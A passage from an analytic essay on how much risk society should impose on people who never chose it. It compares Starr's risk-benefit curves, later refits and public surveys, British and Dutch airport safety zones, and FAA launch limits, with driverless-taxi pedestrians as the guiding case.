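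Starr claimed less for the number than many of his readers did. In 1970, as dean of engineering at UCLA, he wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had discussed the paper in a newspaper column, that he had "made no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He had only wanted to describe the historical balance between benefit and risk, and had emphasised that the analysis was approximate and exploratory. He counted only deaths as a first step, and thought a fuller study should include disabilities and other costs. He also recognised that authorities and dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts. That is a serious qualification, since if residents put up with a power station because officials told them it was harmless, the accident record doesn't show what they would have accepted had they known the risk.

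### Refitting the same data

Otway and Cohen worried that people were citing Starr's results without his caveats, almost as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. They used his data points unchanged and fitted the curves by computer.

Starr's curve for involuntary activities was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted a curve to the other three. A power curve has two adjustable numbers, so three points provide almost no test of the fit. In their fits, accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and with the power of 1.8 for voluntary ones, neither of which is close to the third power Starr had proposed.

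Once the powers differ, the benefit no longer cancels out, and the ratio between the curves becomes

voluntary risk ÷ involuntary risk = constant × benefit^(1.8 − 6) = constant × benefit^(−4.2)

Otway and Cohen's fitted curves cross, so they give no single ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted involuntary risk. If the ratio is 1,000 for activities worth $200 a year, it falls to about 54 at $400 and reaches one at a little over $1,000. At $2,000, people would accept involuntary risks some 16 times greater than voluntary ones. The sixth power isn't a discovery about human behaviour, because, as they acknowledge, there are so few points that moving one changes the curve drastically. They ran the regressions only as an impartial test of Starr's cube law.

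The whole gap between Starr's electricity point and the voluntary curve could come from how an economist values electricity. One method is to estimate how much poorer the country would be without it, and another is to use the recorded output of the industry that sells it. In the early 1970s, electricity, gas and sanitary services together contributed $25 billion to the American economy, or roughly $100 a head at most, a tenth of Starr's figure. Otway and Cohen do not say which figure is right. But if the electricity point had been exactly 1,000 times below a cubic voluntary curve at $1,000, moving it to $100 would have put it on the curve, because a tenfold fall in benefit lowers the curve by a factor of 1,000.

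Starr also based the cube law on miners' pay, having found that accident rates in mining rose with about the third power of the hourly wage. Otway and Cohen object that most of a wage pays for work, not danger. They subtracted the basic wage for coal mining, which they put at about $2 an hour in 1967, and found that accident rates rose roughly in proportion to the rest. Both results can come from the same data. In a hypothetical example, one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another pays $4.00 and has four times the accident rate. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and 1.6 cubed is about four. After subtracting $2, the pay for danger is 50 cents in the first mine and $2 in the second, which is also four times as much. Neither version fits the fact that larger coal mines generally paid better than small ones, although the small ones had more accidents. When other researchers added more mining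 industries and more states, they concluded that the data did not justify any general relationship.

Starr's choice of involuntary risks matters more for pedestrians than the curve-fitting does. Two of the three usable points on his involuntary curve were motor vehicles and commercial aviation. Nearly everyone who dies in an airliner crash bought a ticket or worked on board, and many of those who die on the roads were driving. Starr had reasons to call such travel involuntary, since modern life makes it hard to avoid, but most of these people were users with poor alternatives rather than bystanders. So even a perfectly measured gap between his curves would not show how much less risk people tolerate from a technology they never used.

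Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control over a risk and the chance to avoid it play an important part in whether people accept it. They rejected only the attempt to quantify this effect from Starr's data, calling the attempt speculative.

### Asking people instead

Because of doubts about revealed preference, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, smoking, surgery, pesticides and nuclear power.

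Some participants rated how much each activity benefited society, and others rated its risk of death. In both cases they gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as much. Everyone then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or could be riskier, and by how many times its risk should change. The answer gave a *risk adjustment factor*. An activity that ought to be twice as safe had a factor of 2, and one that could be twice as risky had a factor of 0.5. The researchers then calculated

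acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ risk adjustment factor

Finally, participants rated each activity on nine seven-point scales. The scales measured how voluntary the risk was, how soon it took effect, how well the people exposed to it understood it, how well scientists understood it, how far skill or care could control it, how new it was, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, how much dread it inspired, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

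Half of the judgements in 1978 were that an activity should be safer, 40 per cent that its risk was acceptable and 10 per cent that it could be riskier. This is a problem for Starr, whose argument assumed that society had already reached an acceptable balance. There was also little relationship between perceived risks and perceived benefits. After the adjustment there was a modest one, with participants accepting somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit was 0.42 among those who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits.

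Starr treated voluntariness as the main influence on how much risk people accept for a given benefit. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that in surveys of this kind familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seemed to influence the relationship. In describing Starr's finding, it uses food preservatives as the example of an involuntary hazard, though his curve did not include them or anything similar.

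In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey online in August 2013 with a more varied group of Americans. They recruited 83 people and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions, leaving 75. People still ranked the 30 activities in much the same order as in 1978 (the correlation was 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits), but they were far more content with them. Only 26 per cent of judgements called for more safety, and 66 per cent found the risk acceptable. The earlier link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared, with a correlation that was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

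The published averages allow a rough check of Starr's claim. Among participants who rated risks, the mean acceptable risk was about 26 for the ten most voluntary activities, such as skiing, smoking and hunting, and about 19 for the ten most involuntary, such as nuclear power, pesticides and vaccination. The ratio is 1.3, which shows that people weren't applying anything like a thousandfold double standard on the scale they were using. It cannot refute Starr's factor of a thousand, because average risk ratings ranged only from 17 for food colouring to 77 for handguns, and the real death rates differ far more than that. In some cases these participants were stricter about voluntary risks. They thought skiing should be 12 times safer and that pesticides could be riskier than they were.

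The list of activities was also poorly suited to studying involuntary risk. Only nuclear power, pesticides and electric power scored above the midpoint of 4 on a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Participants placed two of Starr's three usable involuntary points on the voluntary side, rating commercial aviation 2.88 and motor vehicles 3.04.

More importantly, each activity got a single score for everyone it might kill. Participants rating motor vehicles were reminded to consider drivers, passengers, cyclists and pedestrians together. If some of an activity's risks were voluntary and others were not, participants were supposed to pick a score towards the middle of the scale. Handguns scored 2.76, which may be a fair average for owners who shoot themselves by accident and people shot by someone else, but it describes neither group. Participants could not rate drivers and pedestrians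 separately, even if they had firm views about them.

### Why voluntariness is hard to isolate

Even with a better list, it would have been hard for the survey to separate voluntariness from the traits that tend to accompany it. In the 2013 data, activities that people rated as more involuntary also tended to be less controllable (the correlation was 0.80 in size), newer (0.71) and less well understood by the people exposed to them (0.64). Slovic and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier surveys, where people tended to rate "voluntary" hazards as controllable and well known.

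A correlation of 0.80 means that controllability accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in voluntariness across the activities (0.80 squared). Only the other 36 per cent can help to distinguish the two, so the 30 activities are about as informative as 11 would be if the two ratings were uncorrelated. Taking account of newness and knowledge as well leaves even less. A larger sample of participants wouldn't solve this, because the involuntary activities among the 30 would still be mostly the uncontrollable ones.

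Fox-Glassman and Weber estimated that, with the other eight characteristics held constant, each one-point move towards involuntary raised perceived risk by 10.2 points. The effect was large on their scale and statistically significant. But the same model oddly predicts that an activity will seem 14.7 points riskier for each one-point increase in how controllable it is. In the 1978 data, neither voluntariness nor controllability had any noticeable correlation with perceived risk.

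The two estimates are easier to interpret together. Given the spread of the ratings and the correlation between them, an activity rated one point more involuntary is typically rated about 0.7 of a point less controllable. The model adds 10.2 points for the difference in voluntariness and subtracts about 10.6 for the difference in controllability, so the two nearly cancel. The separate effect of voluntariness therefore applies when one activity is more involuntary than another but no less controllable, which is rare among the activities on the list. The estimate also concerns perceived risk, and people may accept a risk they think is large. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of all, yet on average thought that level of risk was about right.

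Factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, also shows the overlap. In 1978, voluntariness belonged almost entirely to a dimension that also included newness, poor knowledge and lack of control. In 2013, it was split about equally between two dimensions, unfamiliarity and dread. Together they accounted for 83 per cent of its variation, leaving about a sixth that might reflect something specific to choice.

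*Facts and Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) goes further. The study was not designed to test Starr, but it found that the demand for strict standards may come from other features of involuntary hazards, above all their potential for catastrophe, rather than from involuntariness itself. People think of nuclear accidents when they think of involuntary risk, and a nuclear accident could kill a great many people at once. The later data support this only in part. Catastrophic potential is a good explanation for nuclear power, which had nearly the highest of the 30 activities in 2013, but a weaker one for food preservatives. Pesticides and electric power were somewhat above average. Across all 30 activities, involuntariness had a correlation of only 0.39 with catastrophic potential, about half its correlation with lack of control.

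The right limits for a driverless taxi depend on which trait of a risk people are responding to. If it is catastrophe, pedestrians have no claim to a lower limit than passengers, but a software fault that could affect the whole fleet in one evening calls for a strict limit on societal risk. If it is newness, pedestrians and passengers are in the same position, and the limit could be relaxed as driverless cars become familiar. If it is lack of control, the lower limit might even belong to passengers, who can do nothing once the car is moving. People's attitudes support a lower limit for pedestrians in particular only if they are responding to the fact that pedestrians did not choose the risk.

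An experiment could separate these by keeping the hazard fixed. Researchers might describe a taxi fleet with a given failure rate, then tell some participants that the passenger chose the taxi over a convenient bus and others that the passenger's employer insisted on it. Both passengers would have the same ride, control and knowledge, so any difference in the failure rate participants accept would come from the choice. Studies of residents near airports and of self-driving cars can at least hold the technology constant, which neither Starr nor the 30-activity surveys did.

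Economists could instead ask how much people would pay to prevent one death among those who chose a risk and one among those who did not. If the answers were $10 million and $30 million, a bystander's death would have three times the weight of a user's in a cost-benefit analysis. How much lower the bystander's risk should be depends on how quickly safety becomes more expensive. Suppose that halving a risk always doubles the total cost of controlling it. The risk that minimizes the combined cost of safety measures and deaths is then proportional to one over the square root of the weight, so tripling the weight lowers the risk by a factor of only about 1.7. To lower it by a factor of 1,000, one bystander's death would have to count as much as a million users' deaths. The exact figures depend on the cost assumption, but it is hard to believe that anyone values the lives of passengers and pedestrians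 so differently.

Any such question needs careful wording. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980; not the similarly titled text) describes an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses were. When asked for the death rate from influenza, participants gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. When told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die, their answer worked out to six per 100,000. Both answers estimate the same rate, but they differ by a factor of more than 60.

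People's answers also depend on the period over which a risk is stated. A single car trip in the United States at that time had about a one in 3.5 million chance of ending in a death, which makes a seat belt look unnecessary. Over 50 years of driving the chance was about one in a hundred, and in a pilot study people who considered this lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts. A company that asks residents about the risk per taxi trip may well get a more tolerant answer than a regulator who asks about the risk over a lifetime of walking. If the risks to both groups of potential victims are presented in the same format, some of this distortion should cancel out of the ratio between their limits, though it would still affect the limits themselves.

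### Whether public attitudes should set the limit

Even if a careful survey found that people want pedestrians to face a hundred times less risk than passengers, a regulator would still have to decide whether to follow it.

One reason not to take the public's demands at face value is that people often have the facts wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that participants thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. The researchers attribute many such errors to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two newspapers they examined carried about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. One person killed by a driverless taxi could easily get more coverage than hundreds killed by ordinary cars. If residents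 demand a strict limit because they believe driverless taxis kill someone every week, the regulator should correct that belief before giving weight to the demand.

Linnerooth-Buyer worries that officials may overreact to rare, striking hazards while doing too little about voluntary ones such as driving, diet and smoking. Giving harm to involuntary victims a thousand times more weight would make this imbalance worse.

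Mistakes about frequency explain only part of the disagreement between experts and the public. When researchers asked laypeople how many deaths a hazard causes in a year, their estimates were somewhat similar to the technical ones. When researchers asked how *risky* it was, their answers also reflected factors like the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Experts mostly answered both questions with the expected number of deaths. A resident who calls the taxis too risky may have a fair idea of how many people they kill, and may be objecting that nobody asked the residents.

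Some critics of the surveys went further. Harry Otway, who had refitted Starr's curves, and Thomas argued in 1982 that the debate the research served was really about whether the institutions making decisions were legitimate and whether hazards and benefits were fairly shared. Slovic and colleagues thought this too cynical, and argued that understanding how people think about risk can inform policy even if it can't settle every question. But the criticism fits the pedestrian's case rather well. If the complaint is that a company imposes risks on people who get nothing in return, measuring their aversion more precisely does not answer it, though giving them some of the benefit or a say in the decision might.

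Leaving the matter to experts also has problems. *Facts vs. Fears* describes seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, but none did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also point out that managing a hazard usually requires ordinary people to cooperate by obeying safety rules, accepting substitutes and voting. A taxi regulator needs pedestrians to respect crossings and residents to tolerate the fleet, and calling their objections irrational is unlikely to achieve either.

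It is also unclear whose attitudes would count. Participants in 2013 agreed only weakly on how much safer each activity should be. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the two groups scored 0.21 and 0.28, compared with 0.50 in 1978. An average of such different views may describe hardly anyone. In an average, as in a vote, the riders' tolerance can also outweigh the objections of people who only walk.

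Attitudes also change, often for reasons unrelated to consent. In 1978, nuclear power rated far above the other activities for both dread and unfamiliarity. By 2013 it ranked only tenth out of 30 for unfamiliarity, although people living near reactors had no more choice about them than before. A limit based on public attitudes would probably loosen as people got used to driverless taxis. But if the limit is lower because pedestrians never agreed to the risk, it should not be relaxed just because the taxis have become familiar.

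So a regulator should take the public's reasons more seriously than its numbers. "I never chose this and I get nothing from it" is a good reason for a lower limit whether or not most people share it, and surveys can help a regulator find out which reasons people have. But neither Starr's curves nor the surveys of 30 activities give a regulator grounds for choosing between a ratio of ten, the one between HSE's ceilings for workers and the public, and Starr's ratio of a thousand. If the limit for passengers were one death in 10,000 a year, then in a city of 500,000 equally exposed residents, a ratio of ten would permit five pedestrian deaths a year and Starr's ratio would permit one every 20 years.

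## Safety zones around British and Dutch airports

People who live at the end of a runway are at risk from aircraft even if they never fly. *Costs and Benefits of Land Use Restrictions near Airports* (Blom and Rietveld, 2006) cites figures showing that take-off and landing account for about 6 per cent of flight time but about 70 per cent of the chance of an accident. Much of the danger to people on the ground is therefore concentrated in a few places, and a government can reduce it by controlling who lives there. According to *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011), by DEGAS, an expert group that advised the Dutch government on aviation safety, only Britain and the Netherlands had airport policies based on the risk to an individual. The Dutch limits were ten times stricter than the British ones.

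### Mapping the risk

The British limits go back to *Third Party Risk Near Airports and Public Safety Zone Policy*, which Evans, Foot, Mason and colleagues wrote for the government in 1997. Their model has three parts. The first is how often aircraft crash, the second is where they come down relative to the runway, which the team estimated from the positions of 354 past accidents, and the third is how large an area a crash destroys. Together they give the individual risk at any point on the map:

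yearly risk at a point = flights per year × crashes per flight × chance that a crash destroys that point

Suppose an airport has 200,000 flights a year, and one flight in ten million crashes outside the airport boundary. That makes 0.02 crashes a year, or one every 50 years. If a garden near the runway has a one-in-2,000 chance of lying in the area a crash destroys, a person who never left it would have a yearly risk of one in 100,000. Repeating the calculation across the map and joining points of equal risk produces contours. If the number of flights doubles and nothing else changes, the risk at every point doubles and the contours move outwards.

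The Dutch model works in much the same way. It uses an aircraft's maximum take-off weight to estimate the area a crash would destroy, and allows for how heavily the airport uses each runway and flight path (Bijsterbosch and Vinkx 2018, *Effectiviteit externe veiligheidsbeleid luchthaven Schiphol*). At Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, the long tips of the contours come mostly from aircraft that land short of the runway. Aircraft more often run off the far end after landing, but they stop within 750 metres, where there are no homes.

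The contours show the risk to a person who stays in one place, outdoors, all year. Someone who works there for 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours faces about a fifth of that risk. A government could therefore allow a workplace where it forbids a house without assuming that workers have consented to the risk.

### The ceiling for residents

HSE's ceiling for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, was roughly the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted in the 1980s. For the public, HSE divided that figure by ten, because society imposes the risk on them for its wider benefit. HSE pointed out that the result, 1 in 10,000, was about the average risk of dying on the roads.

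This is the clearest official use of a ratio between the risk ceilings for people who accept a risk and people who don't. HSE explains why the public's ceiling should be lower, but not why it should be ten times lower rather than five or thirty. The comparison with road deaths is also out of date. British road deaths have fallen by about two-thirds since the late 1980s, so the same comparison today would suggest a ceiling nearer 1 in 40,000.

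Evans and colleagues applied the public ceiling to people living near airports. After focus groups with residents and a cost-benefit analysis, they recommended removing homes inside the 1 in 10,000 contour and preventing new ones from being built inside the 1 in 100,000 contour. In July 1998, ministers told Parliament that they would set the zones using risk contours based on the traffic they expected in fifteen years (Hansard, 1998). The method later changed, but AEF (2020), a group that campaigns on the environmental effects of aviation, reported that the government's maximum tolerable risk for third parties was still 1 in 10,000 a year.

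The two contours are an example of constrained cost-benefit analysis, and hypothetical figures show why the limits differ for existing and new homes. Suppose that preventing a death is worth £2 million and that 2.3 people live in each house. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, removing the danger to one household is worth £46 a year, or £2,300 over 50 years. That is too little to justify demolishing a £200,000 house, but enough to justify building a new one elsewhere if an equally good site costs £1,000 more.

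At 1 in 10,000, the benefit over 50 years rises to £23,000, still far less than the price of the house. On these figures, cost-benefit analysis would never justify removing an existing home, even at the ceiling. Homes are removed because the ceiling applies whatever the cost. Residents at the highest risk therefore owe their protection almost entirely to this ceiling, which HSE set by dividing another figure by ten.

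### Britain's fixed triangles

For about two decades, British planners used zones based on these contours. CAA's *Public Safety Zones*, a consultation page from Britain's aviation regulator, describes an outer boundary based on the 1 in 100,000 contour and an inner one based on the 1 in 10,000 contour. NATS, the air traffic control company, modelled the contours for each airport. When it decided to stop, the regulator proposed giving every airport zones of a standard length.

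The Department for Transport's *Control of development in airport public safety zones* (2021) adopted most of this proposal. Airports with more than 18,000 commercial flights a year have a triangular safety zone at each end of the runway, 280 metres wide at the landing threshold and tapering away from it. The zone is 1,000 metres long at airports with fewer than 45,000 commercial flights a year and 1,500 metres at busier ones. An inner zone covers the first 500 metres. As of October 2025, the department had not revised the policy, which it intends to review every ten years.

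The larger triangle covers 21 hectares. DEGAS gives the earlier zones at large airports as roughly 350 metres wide and 3,500 metres long, or about 61 hectares, so the new zones are about a third of the size. The department based the new shape on recent data about where aircraft had crashed outside airports.

The fixed triangles are easy to draw and don't imply more precision than the accident data can support, but they weaken the link between the zone and a resident's risk. The 2021 policy gives no yearly probability for either boundary, and the triangle stops growing above 45,000 flights. An airport with 460,000 flights a year therefore has the same zones as one with 46,000, although with similar aircraft and flight paths, a house just beyond the tip would be ten times as likely to be hit at the busier airport. The 1 in 10,000 ceiling is meant to protect each resident, but zones that stay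 the same size as traffic grows can't guarantee that every resident's risk remains below it.

Inside the inner zone, the department expects the airport to offer to buy every home and every building used as an all-day workplace, and then to demolish what it buys. The offer stays open indefinitely. An airport can apply for compulsory purchase, but it must show a compelling case in the public interest.

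People may stay in the rest of the triangle, but the policy aims to prevent any increase in the number living, working or gathering there. A household may add a granny annexe. Golf courses and allotments are acceptable, but clubhouses and children's playgrounds are not. These distinctions mostly depend on how many people would be present and for how long.

The department also treats new roads and railways much like buildings. A driver on a motorway crosses the zone in under a minute, so the risk to any one driver is tiny. But averaged over a day, a six-lane motorway holds about as many people per hectare as a housing estate. A limit on individual risk would not cover the motorway, but the department counts it because a crash could kill many people at once.

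### Schiphol after the 1992 crash

On 4 October 1992, an El Al cargo plane lost two engines from one wing after taking off from Schiphol. It turned back for an emergency landing, became unstable and hit a ten-storey apartment building in the Bijlmer, a suburb of Amsterdam. *Societal Risk around Amsterdam Airport Schiphol* (Post, Kooi and Weijts, 2006) reports that the crash killed 39 people on the ground, as well as the crew.

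The Dutch government had already begun work on risk limits for the airport, and the crash made it more urgent. Its earlier policy allowed a risk of up to 5 in 100,000 a year in the safety zones. The later one lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000 and marked homes above it for demolition. Where the annual risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, existing homes may stay but nobody may build new ones. The government made an exception, for economic reasons, for small offices and businesses with no more than 22 employees per hectare.

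Safety zones at the ends of runways would do little to prevent another crash like the one in Amsterdam's Bijlmer district. A damaged aircraft circling back to the airport can come down almost anywhere along its path, and a rule strict enough to keep people out of all those places would force much of Amsterdam's population to move.

Even inside the demolition zone, Parliament decided that anyone living there when the rules took effect could stay. Once the lawful occupants move out, nobody else may move in, and the authorities buy the house and demolish it. The Compendium voor de Leefomgeving's *External safety risks near Schiphol airport* counted 62 homes in the zone in 2000 and 37 in 2008. By 2015, according to Bijsterbosch and Vinkx, there were 17. The outer zone still had about 1,000.

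Homes near Dutch chemical plants must be demolished at a risk of 1 in a million, but homes near Schiphol can face ten times that risk before the government calls for demolition. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx explain that applying the stricter limit at the airport would have meant clearing parts of Aalsmeer, Amstelveen and Zwanenburg, with very large social consequences. The limits differ because there are many more homes near the runways, not because of anything about the residents' consent, since people near a chemical plant and people near a runway have about equally good reasons to object.

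Dutch law also limits the number of homes inside the 1 in a million contour, so that the area as a whole is no less safe than in 1990. The limit was originally about 780 homes. Officials later updated the housing data and corrected the model, which raised the limit to 3,300 for the same level of protection. The forecast for 2018 put only about 1,000 homes inside the contour, mainly because aircraft had become safer. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx calculated that the airport could double its traffic to about a million flights a year before breaking the limit. The limit therefore barely constrains the airport, as the Dutch Safety Board had complained in 2017. Because it counts homes, it would also let the risk to one family rise as long as enough other homes moved outside the contour.

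Societal risk, by contrast, rose. Post and colleagues found that the chance of a crash killing more than 40 people on the ground nearly doubled between 1990 and 2005, as flights increased and companies built offices and cargo buildings near the runways. About 90 per cent of this risk was concentrated on 800 hectares of land. Since January 2018, municipalities in a wider area around the airport have had to explain how their building plans take account of a crash with many victims. The government chose not to set a numerical limit.

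### What residents would accept in rent

Blom and Rietveld tried to find out whether demolishing homes near Schiphol was worth the cost. They surveyed 534 people from municipalities next to the airport, recruited through local newspapers and flyers in shopping centres. Each respondent chose between three rented homes that differed only in rent and in the risk of being killed by a crashing aircraft. The yearly risk ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. Depending on what they already paid, respondents could save between €5 and €30 a month by choosing the most dangerous home.

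A tenant's refusal puts a lower bound on how much they value safety. A tenant living alone who turns down €30 a month gives up €360 a year to avoid an extra 4 in 100,000 risk of death. Dividing €360 by that risk gives a value of at least €9 million for each death prevented.

About 70 per cent chose the safest home, and many seemed to want it whatever the discount, which made the answers difficult to analyse. In the simplest statistical model, a larger discount made a home *less* attractive. Adding a fixed preference for the safest home fitted the data better but implied that people liked risk, which gave a negative value of life. The results made economic sense only when Blom and Rietveld let the preference for the safest home vary with income. That model gave a value of life of €9.2 million. It fitted the data less well than the version with a fixed preference, but they chose it on theoretical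 grounds.

They also asked people directly how large a discount they would need. The median answer implied €30 million per death, while the mean was over €140 billion because a few people demanded enormous sums. Blom and Rietveld considered the €30 million too high, since some people had demanded substantial compensation for insignificant increases in risk. They then halved the €9.2 million to reach their final figure of €4.6 million, because people usually ask about twice as much to accept a risk as they would pay to remove one.

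Demolishing 64 homes would have cost about €12 million. With 2.28 people in each home and a risk reduction of 4 in 100,000 a year, demolition would prevent one death about every 170 years. At €4.6 million per death prevented and a 4 per cent annual discount rate, the added safety was worth €0.7 million over 50 years. Sparing the residents aircraft noise was worth another €2.5 million. Blom and Rietveld concluded that the standard was unnecessarily strict. Their conclusion doesn't depend much on their choice of model, because a prevented death would have to be worth more than €60 million for demolition to break even.

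Halving the figure is harder to justify for bystanders than for users. Asking what residents would pay to be safer assumes that the airport may expose them to the risk unless they pay to prevent it. If residents have a right not to be exposed, researchers should ask what they would accept in return for bearing the risk, and the €9.2 million should not be halved. Respondents who wanted the safest home whatever discount was on offer may be insensitive to price, or they may believe that the airport has no right to endanger them. Economists therefore cannot put a price on bystanders' safety without first deciding whether imposing the risk requires bystanders' consent.

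The survey also doesn't show how much more residents want to avoid this risk than users do. Blom and Rietveld's €4.6 million is nearly twice the median of about €2.5 million in the road safety studies they compare it with. But estimates in the airline passenger studies they list range from about €113,000 to €35 million per death, so a resident's life could be valued well above or well below a passenger's.

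A poor cost-benefit result also doesn't refute a limit that is meant to apply whatever the cost. The 64 households faced a risk of around 4 or 5 in 100,000 a year, which is above the Dutch limit but below the British one, so Britain would not have moved them. Whether they should have been moved depends on which limit is right, and a cost-benefit calculation for all 64 together can't settle that.

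### How well anyone can map the risk

DEGAS objected to the Dutch limits because it thought nobody could locate such small risks accurately enough to plan around them. Serious accidents near Dutch airports are too rare to build a model from, so modellers use data on accidents worldwide. Of the more than 1,600 accidents in the database, only 75 were comparable with Dutch conditions, and 66 of those happened on the runway or right next to it, which left nine to show where aircraft might hit people's homes. DEGAS thought the 1-in-a-million contours might be so imprecise that, some way from the airport, they would be hard to distinguish from a random spread of risk, in which case planning rules based on them would do little more than manage public perceptions.

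Later figures also show how scarce the data are. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx estimated the rate of crashes short of the runway at ten large European airports from two accidents in 27.2 million landings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere within a thirtyfold range.

False precision in a risk calculation led Maastricht Aachen Airport to make landings slightly less safe in 2003. A new calculation put 87 homes inside the 1 in 100,000 contour, when officials had been prepared to accept 23. Small changes to the model's assumptions brought the number down to exactly 23. The airport then moved the touchdown point by 300 metres, which shifted the contour until no homes were left inside it. Even with an extension at the other end, this left 150 metres less runway for landing, so aircraft were more likely to run off the end. DEGAS considered 300 metres trivial compared with the uncertainty in the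 contour, so the move did little to make residents safer.

DEGAS recommended small triangular zones like the British ones, with building restrictions inside them and honest information about the risk outside. This is sensible advice about where to ban houses, but a weaker argument for tolerating more risk, because modellers know more about how often aircraft crash than about where. If the danger is spread thinly over a wide area, moving houses won't reduce it, but safer aircraft or fewer flights will. DEGAS recognised that flights could be limited instead, but thought any limit should take the benefits of aviation into account.

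### Whether the residents consented

Many people near an airport moved there after it opened, so one could argue that they accepted the risk and have no claim to a stricter limit than passengers. They could see and hear the aircraft, and some probably paid less for their houses as a result. In Britain, councils must also record the safety zones in the register of local land charges, where a buyer's solicitor should find them.

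Both countries tolerate ten times more risk for existing homes than for new ones. If consent decided the limits, the rules would be more lenient towards new homes, because a person who buys a new house beside a busy runway has chosen the risk more clearly than someone who was there before the runway. The difference makes sense on cost, since demolishing a house is expensive and building one somewhere else usually isn't, but it gives less protection to some of the people with the best claim to it.

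A cheaper house is also poor evidence that residents have been compensated. When a new runway lowers house prices, the existing owners must either stay and bear the risk or sell at a loss. Later buyers pay less, so they may be fairly compensated. Children and people who can't afford to live elsewhere have hardly consented to the risk either, as in Fischhoff's example of people living near a chemical plant.

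Residents who knew of the risk when they moved in accepted the airport as it was then. Schiphol had about 207,000 flights in 1990 and almost 500,000 by 2018. Safer aircraft offset much of that growth, but residents could not have known this in advance. British policy gives residents little protection against expansion. In a 2001 letter quoted in AEF's *Public Safety Zones*, the transport department said that having existing homes inside a new or enlarged zone would not in itself be sufficient reason to refuse an airport development. Planners would weigh the risk alongside other factors.

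Turning down a purchase offer is better evidence of consent than living near the airport. A homeowner who knows the risk, receives a fair offer that never expires and still prefers to stay has come close to giving informed consent. For this reason, DEGAS wanted residents to decide, with the government providing the information and paying those who wished to leave. But the offer goes to the owner, so a tenant may have no say, and in Britain it covers only the first 500 metres. Owners further out may be unable to build on their land, and they aren't automatically entitled to compensation if they are refused planning permission.

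The airport limits also can't be used to calculate a voluntary-to-involuntary ratio for aviation, because neither country sets a matching yearly limit for passengers. They can still be compared with the risk that passengers actually run. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx report a worldwide rate of 0.19 fatal accidents per million flights for the older of the two generations of airliner in common use. Someone who makes ten return trips a year on such aircraft has at most about a 4 in a million chance of dying in a crash that year. The Dutch limit for existing homes is more than twice as high, and the British limit is about 26 times as high. Most residents face far less risk than these limits allow, but the rules would allow a person who never flies to face more risk from aircraft than a regular passenger does.

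A taxi regulator could copy the ceiling more easily than the purchase offer. An airport can protect a family by paying it to move away from a runway, but no taxi operator could make a comparable offer to every pedestrian in a city.

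## Spaceflight and drone rules for participants and the uninvolved public

Regulators of commercial spaceflight and drones have written down what a person must do to count as having agreed to the risk, whereas airport planners can only guess what residents accepted when they moved in. A passenger on an American rocket signs a consent form, and the rules set no numerical limit on the passenger's risk. A launch may go ahead only if the risk to people on the ground, who sign nothing, is below a fixed limit.

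### People on the ground near a launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries in the United States. Since March 2026, according to an FAA (2026) announcement, it has done so entirely under one set of regulations, Part 450. These set separate risk limits for the general public and for *neighbouring operations personnel*, whom the FAA's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019) defined as members of the public inside a launch site or an adjacent one. They have essential work there and know about the launch but don't take part in it. Because their limit is higher, a neighbouring company can keep them at their posts instead of evacuating them.

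The limits apply to *casualties*, meaning deaths and serious injuries, from debris, toxic gas and blast. The current text, reproduced in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, limits the chance of becoming a casualty in a single launch to one in a million for any member of the public and one in 100,000 for any neighbouring worker. It also limits the total expected casualties per launch to 0.0001 among the public and 0.0002 among neighbouring workers.

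The individual limits therefore differ by a factor of ten, but the collective limits differ only by a factor of two. The effective ratio depends on how many people are exposed. Twenty workers who each face a risk of one in 100,000 reach their group's collective limit. If 200 workers are equally exposed, that limit allows each of them a risk of one in a million, while 200 equally exposed residents could each face only half that. For groups of equal size, a worker's permitted risk is ten times a resident's when each group has up to 20 people, and the ratio falls to two at 100 or more.

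All these limits apply to a single launch, so they don't cap anyone's risk over a year. A resident who faced the full one in a million risk at each of 100 launches would have a yearly risk of one in 10,000. That equals the British ceiling for the public, although the British figure counts only deaths. Total expected casualties also rise with the number of launches. Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*, reports that the United States had 217 commercial launches in 2025. If each had posed the full risk allowed to the public as a whole, that launch rate would produce an expected one casualty every 46 years. The government aims for 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035, when the same limit would permit one expected casualty a year.

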